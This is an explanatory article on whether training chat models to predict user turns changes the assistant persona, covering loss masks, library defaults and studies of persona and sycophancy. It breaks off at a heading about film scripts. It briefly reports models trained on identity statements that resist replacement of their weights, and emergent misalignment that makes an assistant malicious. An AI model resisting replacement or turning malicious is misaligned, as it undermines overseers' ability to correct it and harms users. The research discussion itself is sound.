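# Does training a chat model to predict user turns shape its own persona?

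## What does it mean to train a chat model on user turns?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that writes the assistant's next message in a conversation between a person and an AI assistant. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. This process isn't specific to the assistant's messages, so the same model can also write the person's next message.

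Developers usually train chat models only on the assistant's side of the conversation. Some also train the model to predict what the user writes, either on purpose or because they left a software setting at its default. The question is whether this changes the model's own persona, for example by making it describe itself differently, flatter people more, or lose track of which side of the conversation it is writing.

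### From a conversation to a training error

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The usual roles are user, assistant and system, which is for a developer's standing instructions. A language model takes a sequence of tokens as input, so code called a chat template converts the list into one. For each message, the template typically writes a special token that opens the message and names the speaker, then the message, then a token that closes it. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows one chat in the formats of two models that both descend from Mistral-7B. One format puts markers around only the user's messages, while the other labels both speakers. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers.

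To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. According to the guide, some models may continue the user's message instead of answering it if that marker is missing. Although odd for an assistant, this is normal for a program that continues text.

Training runs over the same flat sequence. At each position the model gives its probabilities for the next token, and the training program looks up the probability it gave to the token that really follows. The error is the negative logarithm of that number. Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and the assistant answers "Paris." If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the error there is about 0.11. If, after the user's words "What is the", it gave "capital" a probability of 0.02, the error there is about 3.9. A single pass through the network yields an error for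 every token after the first, whoever wrote it. The standard loss, as Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* defines it, is the sum:

L = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss L, which is a sum over tokens. A loss mask leaves chosen tokens out of that sum. Hugging Face's code does this by setting the labels for those tokens to −100, which the loss calculation ignores.

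### Which tokens each stage counts

Pre-training, the first and largest stage, trains the model to predict all the text in books, news, code and web forums, including every speaker's words, with no such mask. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a forum discussion well requires some model of each participant's goals, style and temperament. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the large base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about gambling legislation and an international convention on plant varieties.

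Post-training is everything developers do after pre-training to turn a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. The loss is the same as in pre-training, but developers usually mask the user's text so that only errors on the assistant's tokens count. In a small exercise Lambert suggests, a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps of fine-tuning with the prompts masked, it gives concise answers and then stops.

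Reinforcement learning comes next, and it trains the model on replies it writes itself. A scoring system rates each sampled reply, and the update makes the reply's tokens more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The user's words don't fit this scheme because the model did not choose them, so Lambert's code sets the mask to zero for prompt tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, extends the rule to anything else the model did not write, such as search results. *Selective Rollout* (2026), which concerns agents that act over many steps, adds that training becomes unstable when text from the environment stays in the loss. User-token loss, meaning training error counted on the user's text, is therefore mostly a matter for supervised fine-tuning, where including that text is a real option.

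### A dial between two kinds of training

A single formula covers the options:

L = L_assistant + λ · L_user

L_assistant is the sum of the errors on the assistant's tokens, L_user is the sum of the errors on the user's tokens, and λ (lambda) is the weight the developer gives L_user. Setting λ to 0 masks the user's text, while setting it to 1 counts every token equally, as in pre-training. Training on L_user alone produces a user language model, which plays the user instead of the assistant.

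The formula simplifies one from *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025), which weights prompts and responses separately. The researchers trained 525 models across combinations of the two weights and tested them on knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation. Their results are therefore evidence of how λ affects a model's capabilities, but only weak evidence of how it affects the model's character.

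How much λ matters depends on how the tokens are split between user and assistant. With U user tokens and A assistant tokens, the user's weighted share of the error terms is λU / (λU + A). If a user pastes in a long article and asks for a short summary, with 900 user tokens and 100 assistant tokens, 90% of the error terms in unmasked training (λ = 1) come from user tokens. If a user asks a one-line question and gets a full answer, with 20 user tokens and 180 assistant tokens, the share is 10%.

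| Conversation | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 user tokens, 100 assistant tokens | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| 20 user tokens, 180 assistant tokens | 0% | 1% | 10% |

At λ = 1, a dataset with equal numbers of these two conversations would draw 77% of its error terms from user turns, and nearly all of those would come from the pasted articles. This matters for any claim about persona because most of what the model learns to predict in such data is pasted text, such as journalism or code. The part in which a person speaks in their own voice may be a few dozen tokens. Two datasets with the same user share could therefore give a model very different amounts of practice at speaking as a person.

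Removing the mask adds the user's errors to the loss and also dilutes the assistant's, because training programs commonly average the loss over the tokens that count. In the summary example, each assistant token has a hundredth of the weight in the average when the user's text is masked and a thousandth when it is not. Chatterjee and colleagues divide by the number of tokens with nonzero weight, so even a tiny λ adds all 900 user tokens to the denominator. If an unmasked model has a weaker or stranger persona, one possible explanation is that it got less training as the assistant.

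### Reading the user is not the same as predicting the user

The model can still read a user turn that is masked during training. Suppose a user writes, "My flight leaves at six from gate B12, where can I eat?" The model sees the whole message when it predicts the reply, and it predicts better if it uses the gate number. Without the mask, training also penalises the model for failing to predict "B12" from the words before it.

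*ReToolSQL* (2026) applies this distinction to a model that queries databases. The returned rows stay visible so later steps can use them, but they are excluded from the training objective, and the model learns when and how to consult a database without learning to recite its contents. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained with loss on the questions reproduced them nearly word for word more often than models trained only on the responses.

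Masked training still changes how the model handles user text, because the same weights process both speakers and errors on the reply pass back through the model's internal representation of the user's message. A masked model therefore learns a good deal about users, but only what helps it answer them. User-token loss also pushes the model to predict the user's wording, opinions and next move correctly, even when this doesn't help it reply.

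### How developers set the mask

Whether a model is trained on user turns can depend on how its conversations are formatted. TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, accepts two formats. If the data are separate prompts and completions, TRL by default computes the loss only on the completion (λ = 0). If each conversation is a single list of messages, it computes the loss on the entire sequence, including user turns (λ = 1), unless the developer turns on `assistant_only_loss`. That setting is off by default in version 1.12.0 and in the documentation's quick-start example.

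The setting also requires the library to identify where the assistant's text begins and ends. The library uses extra markers in the chat template to do this, but many templates lack them. According to Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, TRL supplies corrected templates for common model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and several generations of Qwen. Developers using other models have to check whether the template has the markers.

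Other libraries have tended to exclude user turns from training. In an older version of torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, the option to train on the user's prompt is off by default. Axolotl's *Template-free prompt construction*, from 2024, calls the setting that masks the human's text one of the library's most popular features. If a model's description mentions only "supervised fine-tuning", readers can't tell from it whether the model learned to predict users.

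In conversations with several turns, developers also choose which assistant turns to include in the loss, which is easy to confuse with choosing whether to train on user turns. Lambert describes some developers who include every assistant turn and others who include only the last. Both groups mask the user turns, so λ is zero either way.

### What could change

A persona is a stable set of traits, beliefs and style that one speaker shows in text the model produces. A base model can produce many personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe post-training as teaching the model to play one particular character, the Assistant, and conclude from their experiments that it ties the model to that character only loosely. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces its text, much as one distinguishes a character in a novel from the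 novelist. The distinction is useful here because user-token loss certainly changes the network, but whether it changes the Assistant is an open question.

Training on user turns might shift the Assistant's self-concept, meaning what the model, writing as the Assistant, says or implies about who and what it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) defines self-concept more narrowly, as what the word "I" refers to and what that thing could survive. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on plain statements of identity, after filtering out any that expressed a wish or a value. Models that had learned "I am my weights" became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace those weights and delete every copy. The experiment did not test user-token loss, but it shows that changing how a model describes itself can also change how it behaves.

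The worry about training on user turns is that learning to write as a human, with a job and a body, might lead the model to describe the Assistant as human too. This effect would be hard to detect because assistants already talk this way. Marks and colleagues quote Claude Sonnet 4.5 referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and they trace the habit to the human personas of pre-training. A few human-sounding remarks from a model trained on user turns would therefore prove little unless it were compared with an otherwise identical model trained with those turns masked from the loss.

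Sycophancy might also change. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, the tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test, in which the user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope, the reply must move towards it, and the move must compromise accuracy, independence or proper correction. If someone asks for a caption about how the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a reply that writes it is sycophantic even if it never says "you're right", while a cheerful reply that corrects the error is not. The test has only been piloted, on 48 items, but its last condition is needed here because a model that predicts users well might pick up their vocabulary and tone, and a measure that counted any resemblance to the user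 would count that as sycophancy.

The remaining possibility is that the model slips into the user's role, either by asking for help in the middle of an assistant turn or by finishing its reply and then writing the user's next message. These look alike on the screen but have different explanations. Masked and unmasked training both normally teach the model to predict the token that closes the assistant's turn. Unmasked training on longer conversations also teaches it to predict the user message that follows, so a model trained this way that writes one after closing its own turn is doing what it was trained to do. Chat software normally hides this by stopping at the closing token. A request for help inside the assistant's turn is harder to attribute to formatting, and would be better evidence that the assistant had taken on the user's persona.

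## Why might predicting users change the assistant?

### One network, many characters

Researchers often describe a network that can write both the user and the Assistant as a simulator. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a simulator as a system that can run any character latent in its training data but has no identity of its own. Just as the laws of physics govern rocks and people without being either, a base model contains a general rule for how text continues, and characters appear when someone runs that rule from a particular opening. The paper credits this view to the pseudonymous writer Janus, who set it out in 2022, and to later work by Shanahan and colleagues.

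Marks and colleagues illustrate the idea with a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that writes this well has to track both David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. Marks and colleagues name Janus, Andreas, Shanahan and nostalgebraist among those who discussed the idea before them.

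In the simulator view, the user in a chat transcript is as much a persona as the assistant. The predicted user is typically an adult human who has a problem and asks about it. Training on user turns gives the model more practice at simulating this persona, but the simulator view leaves open whether that practice affects the assistant persona.

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a model to take on a persona. *Fictionalism about Personas* contrasts realism, the view that the model really has the persona's mental states, with simulationism, the view that it simulates the persona. The paper defends a third view, that personas are fictional characters the model generates. This section doesn't need to settle the dispute, because all three views are meant to explain the same behaviour, and the question here is whether training a model to predict user turns changes that behaviour.

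### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues' version of the idea, the persona selection model, holds that post-training refines one of the base model's many personas, the Assistant. In Anthropic's shorter statement of the theory, *persona selection model*, the Assistant is "pure roleplay" before post-training, and the basic picture stays the same afterwards.

The theory suggests that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message. In one case that Marks and colleagues discuss, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states. Archaic bird names point to a nineteenth-century speaker, and the United States had 38 states for part of that century.

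A stricter form of the theory treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense the word has in probability. The model implicitly holds several hypotheses h about who is writing. A training example with input x and output y then reweights them, roughly by Bayes' rule:

p_new(h) ∝ p_old(h) · p(y | x, h)

A hypothesis that made y likely gains weight, and one that made y unlikely loses it.

When the user's text is masked, y is always something the Assistant wrote. User-token loss adds examples in which y is the user's message, and the same rule then reweights hypotheses about the user. So the theory gives no direct reason for the Assistant to become ruder, needier or more human because users are. Any such effect would have to be indirect.

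Predicting user turns might change the assistant in one way because users talk about the Assistant. They call it brilliant, or a mere machine, or complain that it agrees with everything. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although no training example had demonstrated this. User-token loss would train the model to produce users' remarks about the Assistant, which might similarly change how it plays the Assistant. Still, scattered and contradictory remarks from thousands of users would probably have much less effect than many paraphrases of a single claim.

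The conversation as a whole could also provide evidence about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model simulates a story in which the Assistant is one character, and that the plot shapes what the Assistant does. User turns from people in despair, or from people trying to trick a machine, would then be evidence about what kind of story this is, and therefore about the other characters likely to be in it, including the Assistant.

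### Doubts about the theory

Marks and colleagues find the conditioning account somewhat too strong, because post-trained models do things that a model that only predicted documents would not. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, without chat formatting, it always changed the subject. The same model also shows traces of the Assistant's preferences when it continues a user's turn. Some of the network's internal features, meaning patterns of activity that track a concept, exist only after post-training, though one group of researchers put the share of such features below 1%.

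Views differ on what lies behind the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is a neutral engine, like a computer's operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to run.

Training on user turns could affect the Assistant differently under each view. If the model is a neutral engine, the Assistant's traits can still appear in other speakers' text, which Marks and colleagues call persona leakage. Nothing obvious prevents users' traits from leaking into the Assistant's text as well. If a mechanism selects personas, training on user tokens gives it a better-trained human persona to select, which might make the model more likely to slip into the user's role. Both the reverse leakage and the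 slip are inferences that go beyond the evidence from Marks and colleagues.

We also don't know how long the theory will hold. Language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, which suggests that this stage mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. But small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to learn something new. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to allow more behaviour that no simulated character explains, though they did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

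### Where an effect could come from

The mathematics of the loss narrows the search. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a conversation is a sum over its turns, and the turns fall into two groups:

log p(conversation) = Σ log p(user turn | all earlier text) + Σ log p(assistant turn | all earlier text)

L_user and L_assistant are the two sums with their signs reversed. Each assistant turn depends on the user's words but not on the probability the model assigned to them, and once the model is in use, a real person writes those words.

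An ordinary chat model uses the same network to predict users and to write replies, so training it to predict users can affect its replies only through the weights the two tasks share. If a developer instead used two networks with no weights in common, further training of the user network would not change the replies.

The size of the effect depends on how the two jobs overlap. Let B be any number that measures a trait of the Assistant, such as the probability of a flattering reply to a fixed prompt. One small training step of size η changes it by approximately

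ΔB ≈ −η (∇B · ∇L_assistant + λ ∇B · ∇L_user)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights makes a quantity rise fastest. The term with λ is the immediate contribution of user-token loss. It is zero if the adjustments that improve predictions of users have no bearing on the trait, and otherwise it can have either sign. The algebra alone permits a more flattering Assistant, a less flattering one, or no change.

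It seems likely that the model represents users and the Assistant with some of the same features. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues, who found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on text in which humans show those traits. Injecting these features into the network's activity produced the same behaviour in the Assistant. If the model uses one representation of sarcasm for every speaker, training it to predict sarcastic users will probably affect a representation the Assistant also uses. That need not make the Assistant sarcastic, because predicting users well also requires telling sarcastic speakers from sincere ones, and getting better at this might help the model keep the user and Assistant roles separate.

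L_user and L_assistant reward correct probabilities at different positions in the text, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data could minimise both at once. Its replies to the kinds of message in its training data would then be the same for any λ ≥ 0. Real fine-tuning uses limited data and stops early, so predicting user turns could still change the assistant's replies, especially in conversations unlike the training set. A persona test that reused the training prompts could easily miss this effect.

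### A toy case

Predicting user turns and writing the Assistant's replies may draw on the same assumption about who the user is. A short message rarely reveals what its writer is like, so the model has to rely on an expectation. User-token loss trains that expectation directly, which could change how the Assistant behaves.

Suppose the Assistant is rude with probability 0.3 beside a rude user and 0.1 beside a polite one, much as people in online arguments answer in kind. Let r be the probability that the user is rude, given the message. The chance of a rude reply is then

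P = 0.3r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.2r

Suppose also that the model at first expects 20% of users to be rude, and that training on a hostile set of user turns raises this to 90%. A message like "What time is it in Lagos?" doesn't indicate whether the user is rude, so r equals the expected share, and the chance of a rude reply rises from 0.14 to 0.28. If the message opens with an insult, r is 1 before and after training, and the chance of a rude reply stays at 0.3.

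A curt message falls in between. If rude users are three times as likely as polite ones to send it, Bayes' rule gives r = 0.43 under the old expectation and 0.96 under the new one.

| What the message reveals | Chance of a rude reply, 20% expected rude | Chance of a rude reply, 90% expected rude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| A hint of rudeness | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| The user is rude | 0.30 | 0.30 |
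| The user is polite | 0.10 | 0.10 |

How the Assistant treats each kind of user stays the same, and only the model's prediction of which kind it is talking to changes. Yet a researcher who tested only bland questions would report that the Assistant had become twice as rude, while one who tested only insults would report no change.

Ordinary fine-tuning could block this route. If the replies in the dataset are courteous to everyone, L_assistant lowers the 0.3 towards 0.1, and at 0.1 the model's expectations about users no longer matter. The route stays open for traits that the replies don't settle, which could include how the Assistant describes itself if few replies mention it.

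### Privilege and dominance

It is just as reasonable to treat user-token loss as the default and masking as the intervention, the reverse of the framing so far, because pre-training computed loss on every speaker's words.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the systems people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether the beliefs and desires are genuine. The model predicts the human's words as well as the Assistant's, but he attributes these states to the Assistant, partly because post-training has fine-tuned only that persona. G. and Lindsey similarly argue that post-training breaks the symmetry between the Assistant and other characters, because it typically trains only the Assistant's outputs. Developers may also select those outputs for task success or human approval, not just for resemblance to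 existing text. G. and Lindsey suggest that the model may then move from simulating the character to "enaction", in which it treats the character's words as its own actions, which affect what it will read next.

If they are right, the Assistant is a privileged persona, meaning that the model handles it differently from other personas. Its words might be unusually predictable, its traits might be unusually hard to change, or some part of the network might be used only for it. Dominance is a stronger condition, in which the Assistant's traits also override those of other speakers. A pirate's dialogue might fill up with polite caveats, or the model might lose the ability to write a convincing user. The Assistant could be privileged without being dominant.

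The evidence for privilege is fairly good. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when it is almost certain of one. In simulated conversations with five post-trained models, entropy was much lower on assistant turns than on user turns. That comparison is weak because a different, smaller model had written the user turns. So they also gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the same responses labeled as assistant turns, labeled as user turns, and with no chat template. Under every label, entropy was lower on the model's own responses than on those of other models, and the assistant label lowered it further. For the base model, entropy on the Instruct model's responses was similar to entropy on other models' responses, and the labels had only a modest effect.

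They also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more certain on its own text than on other models' text only when the text had the assistant label. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, this gap also appeared under the user label and with no label, and reinforcement learning then widened it. This hints at dominance, but it concerns how certain the model is while processing text and doesn't show the Assistant's manners appearing in a user's speech.

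G. and Lindsey name specialisation on assistant turns and the way developers select training data as possible causes of the effect. They studied existing models and released checkpoints, so they could not separate the two by changing the loss mask. If specialisation is the cause, a model trained with user-token loss should show a smaller difference between the labels.

G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found a different sign of privilege in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. He had the model summarise 30 news articles in the voices of 22 personas, among them a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. He then asked it, in each voice, whether it had written a given summary. For distinctive personas such as the pirate, the drop in the model's entropy on the text from the plain Assistant's voice to the persona's predicted a "yes" well. He also tried 22 other personas as the baseline in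 place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive voices, the Assistant ranked among the top three baselines, and no other persona did as well overall. For voices close to the Assistant's own, it ranked 15th or lower out of 23.

So the Assistant seems to serve as a reference point for characters far from it. However, this result consists of correlations in one model, and every persona came from instructing the Assistant to play a part. None was a predicted user, so the result doesn't include the comparison that matters for the mask.

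User-token loss would restore only part of the symmetry between user and Assistant. It would train the model on both speakers' words during supervised fine-tuning, but later stages would still train only the Assistant, and towards goals other than imitation. In OLMo-3, the model's extra certainty on its own text extended beyond the assistant label during those later stages. They might also erase any difference that user-token loss had created earlier.

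### Four hypotheses

These arguments support four hypotheses, and different ones may hold for different traits.

The roles may stay separate. The chat template always marks who is speaking, so the network can learn to write each speaker differently. OLMo-3 after supervised fine-tuning is a small example of learning that stayed tied to a label.

The model may learn a trait from the user's text and then show it in the Assistant's. The best-known case of a trait spreading widely is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes the Assistant malicious in general. In that case, though, the model learned the fault from the Assistant's own turns.

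User-token loss may change the Assistant only by reducing overfitting. A small dataset of short replies is easy to memorise, and predicting the user's text as well gives the network more to fit. The Assistant might then give better answers or stay closer to its earlier character. If so, it wouldn't matter who the users were, because any varied text could have the same effect.

Finally, masking user tokens may let the Assistant dominate. A masked model gets no further practice at predicting users after pre-training, while every update trains it to predict the Assistant. Training on user tokens as well would preserve the model's ability to play other characters. The difference would show mainly in user-turn generation, a test in which the model continues a conversation under the user label. But this training could also weaken the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues describe models as only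 loosely tethered to the Assistant, and more practice at writing as someone else might loosen the tie further.

| Hypothesis | Effect of user-token loss on the Assistant | Does it matter who the users are? | What a masked model writes as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles stay separate | None | No | A plausible user, if less accurate |
| Traits carry over | A shift towards the users in the data | Yes | No clear prediction |
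| Less overfitting | Better or steadier replies, mainly with small datasets | No | No clear prediction |
| Masking lets the Assistant dominate | Little, or a looser hold on the persona | Not much | Text that resembles the Assistant |

Comparing one masked model with one unmasked model would not be enough to tell these apart. A better experiment would take a set of conversations and make a second version in which the users also mention their jobs, families and bodies, while the replies stay word for word the same. Training a masked and an unmasked model on each version gives four models. If traits carry over, removing the mask should make the Assistant describe itself in human terms more often, and the increase should be larger with the autobiographical users. Comparing the two masked models would show how much of any change comes from merely having the users' personal details in context.

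A fifth model, masked but trained on an equal amount of unrelated text, would test the overfitting hypothesis. If any extra text is enough, this model should show the same benefits as the unmasked models. All five would need the same total weight on the assistant's tokens, so that dilution could not explain a difference. The test prompts should include bland openings as well as revealing ones, because the effect in the toy case is largest when the message reveals least about its writer.

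## What happens when the loss includes the user's text?

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies only the loss on user turns and then measures how the assistant describes itself, how much it flatters people, or whether it mixes up the two roles. Researchers have trained hundreds of models with different loss masks, but nearly always to see which mask gives the best scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and writing. Only one comparison, in the appendix of a study of film dialogue, comes close to measuring persona.

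### Long prompts and short answers

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on each of seven datasets, once with the loss on the response alone and once with the loss on both the instruction and the response. They scored the models on 18 standard language tasks and on open-ended benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. Including the instruction in the loss raised the mean score on the 18 tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points for every dataset, and raised the share of AlpacaEval comparisons won for six of the seven.

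| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval wins, masked → unmasked | Safety and helpfulness, masked → unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.1% → 32.9% | 43.3 → 43.5 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 13.4% → 15.1% | 43.7 → 45.3 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 16.3% → 19.5% | 47.7 → 44.6 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.5% → 30.8% | 42.7 → 44.0 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.1% → 10.1% | 55.1 → 54.1 |
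| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.4% → 9.8% | 55.4 → 52.6 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 36.2% → 44.2% | 42.1 → 50.3 |

Removing the mask helped most when the instructions were long and the answers short, as in Less MMLU Chat, where the win rate more than doubled. It also helped more when there were few examples. Shi and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from the large Tülu V2 collection, keeping the instructions about ten times as long as the answers, and the gain was larger for smaller samples. However, LIMA is the smallest of the seven datasets and its win rate barely changed, so a small dataset isn't enough.

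Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, and their evidence for this is good. The unmasked model had a slightly higher error than the masked one on the LIMA answers used in training (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower error on unseen answers from Tülu V2 (1.17 against 1.32). With all seven datasets, the unmasked model's replies to the training prompts also shared less wording with the training answers. A more direct remedy, a penalty for drifting away from the base model, preserved the scores on language tasks but almost destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions.

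The last column of the table, an average of tests of truthfulness, toxic language and moral judgement, is the closest these results come to measuring the assistant's character. The score rose with four datasets and fell with three, with changes ranging from -3.1 to +8.3 points, which doesn't suggest a consistent effect on character. The experiment also can't show whether unmasked models slip into the user's role more often, because Shi and colleagues left the chat template's special tokens out of the loss. The models therefore learned to predict what users write, but not the markers that open a user's turn.

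A few months earlier, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, had tested weights between the two extremes. Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers set the weight on the prompt. The default was 0.01, so customers who didn't change it were training their models very lightly on the prompts. OpenAI's documentation said that training on the prompt could stabilise training when answers were short, but Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no study that had tested this.

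One study fine-tuned 60 models, using two 7B Llama models, three datasets and ten different weights on the prompt's loss, and ran each on 13 benchmarks. For the two datasets whose answers were longer than the prompts, the weight had no significant relationship with the scores. For the third, whose answers were about a twelfth as long as the prompts, scores rose and then fell as the weight increased, with an estimated best value of 0.24. The researchers concluded that small weights kept the network closer to its pre-trained state, while larger ones reduced memorisation of the training answers. Training was less stable at the small weights that worked well, so stability doesn't explain the improvement. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not do as well.

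What we can learn about predicting users from the third dataset depends on how Huerta-Enochian and Ko made it. They reversed ordinary question-and-answer pairs, so that the model read an AI's answer and had to guess the question. About nine in ten of the prompt tokens come from the input field, which holds mostly the original answers, so putting loss on the "prompt" gave the model practice at writing as an assistant. Unsurprisingly, scores improved most, by around 20 percentage points, on the two benchmarks that ask for long answers, and kept improving up to a weight near 1. On multiple-choice questions and short answers, the improvement was under two points. On two further datasets that were not reversed, scores still seemed to rise with the weight, but the trend was weaker.

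Both studies support the overfitting hypothesis for capabilities. Neither compares training on the user's text with training on an equal amount of unrelated text, so they can't show whether the model benefits from learning about users or just from training on more text.

### Separate weights for the prompt and the response

Chatterjee and colleagues trained the 525 models mentioned earlier using five base models of one to eight billion parameters, three datasets, and 35 combinations of weights. The usual mask did not give the best average result over five benchmarks for any of the 15 pairings of base model and dataset. Full weight on both prompt and response, which Shi and colleagues had recommended for some cases, was best for one pairing. The best combination of weights beat the usual mask by a relative 6.55% on average.

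That average overstates the new method's advantage because it compares the highest of 35 scores with a single score on the same benchmarks. Some of those highest scores will be due to luck. On individual benchmarks, the best weight on the prompt was zero in 32 of 75 cases, so including the prompt did not reliably improve scores.

Shi and colleagues' earlier finding about length deserves more weight than the seemingly opposite result from Chatterjee and colleagues, because it rests on more datasets and on samples of controlled length. In Chatterjee and colleagues' data, a higher prompt weight went with longer answers relative to the prompts. But this is a rank correlation of 0.5 across only three datasets, and chance alone would give a value at least that high half the time.

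They also trained some models on prompts alone, with no loss on the responses. With the large and varied Tülu-v2 dataset, these models beat their base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the two smaller datasets, the improvement appeared mainly on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. So learning to write requests can make a model better at carrying them out. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training on the user's side changes what the model writes on the assistant's side, as the shared-weights argument predicts. However, some instruction data includes worked examples in the prompt, so the models may have learned from a few answers as well.

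Models trained with the usual mask also gave the users' prompts a lower probability than the base models had, even though the loss never counted those tokens. The probability of the responses hardly changed, except in one of the three model families shown. With the best loss weights, Llama and Gemma models gave the prompts a higher probability again. So masked training still changes how a model predicts users. This fits the hypothesis that masking lets the Assistant dominate, but average probabilities can't show whether the model makes users sound like the Assistant or just predicts them less well.

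Chatterjee and colleagues then trained all 525 models further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The weights that had been best before this training still gave an average advantage of 2.44% after it. Some of the mask's effect on capabilities can evidently survive later training, which makes it a little more plausible that an effect on persona would too.

### Predicting what comes back

Two studies from autumn 2026 apply the loss to text the model receives in response to its actions. The text comes from a computer terminal in one study and from a simulated user in the other.

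Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the same 50,000 records of an agent typing commands into a terminal. The masked model learned to predict only the agent's text, while the unmasked model also learned to predict what the terminal printed. Neither learned to predict the original task description. After fine-tuning, the two 4B models performed almost equally on a benchmark of terminal work, solving 4.5% and 4.4% of tasks per attempt. After identical reinforcement learning, the masked model solved 5.6% and the unmasked model 7.2%. On code-editing tasks unlike anything in training, the unmasked model went from 1.0% before reinforcement learning to 13.9% after it, while the masked model went from 1.4% to 9.7%.

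At 8B, the masked model still did better on a single attempt (12.3% against 11.0%), but the unmasked model was more likely to solve a task at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). The unmasked model's choices of command stayed more varied during reinforcement learning, so its repeated attempts included a wider range of approaches.

Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to fine-tuning. At first, the adjustments that improved predictions of the agent also improved predictions of the terminal, but the two sets of adjustments soon became almost unrelated. From then on, the masked model learned very little about the terminal, and it ended up worse at predicting terminal output than the base model. Chatterjee and colleagues had seen much the same with users' prompts.

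A terminal has no personality for the agent to pick up. But if user-token loss worked similarly, a researcher who tested the assistant right after supervised fine-tuning might miss a persona change that emerged later, during reinforcement learning.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a Qwen3-8B assistant to predict how the user would reply to a draft answer. The assistant revises its draft until it predicts a satisfied reply, and only then shows the user an answer. A larger Qwen model plays the user, and after each conversation the researchers also ask it how it would have replied to the discarded drafts. The assistant's loss includes its errors in predicting all these replies. Because this happens during reinforcement learning, it is an exception to the rule that user-token loss belongs to supervised fine-tuning.

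The researchers also trained a version without the prediction loss, keeping the same instructions and the same cycle of drafting and revising. With the loss, the assistant scored higher on its tasks, and under the same reward the user had to send 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing. The model learned to predict the user's reactions to the assistant, usually corrections, questions or acceptances. These reactions are more relevant to the worry about persona than the instructions in the 2024 studies. But Zeng and colleagues measured task performance and user effort rather than persona. Fewer corrections could mean that the assistant understood people better, or partly that it had learned what would satisfy them, and it is hard to tell which when the user is simulated and has a fixed task.

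### Two speakers in a film script

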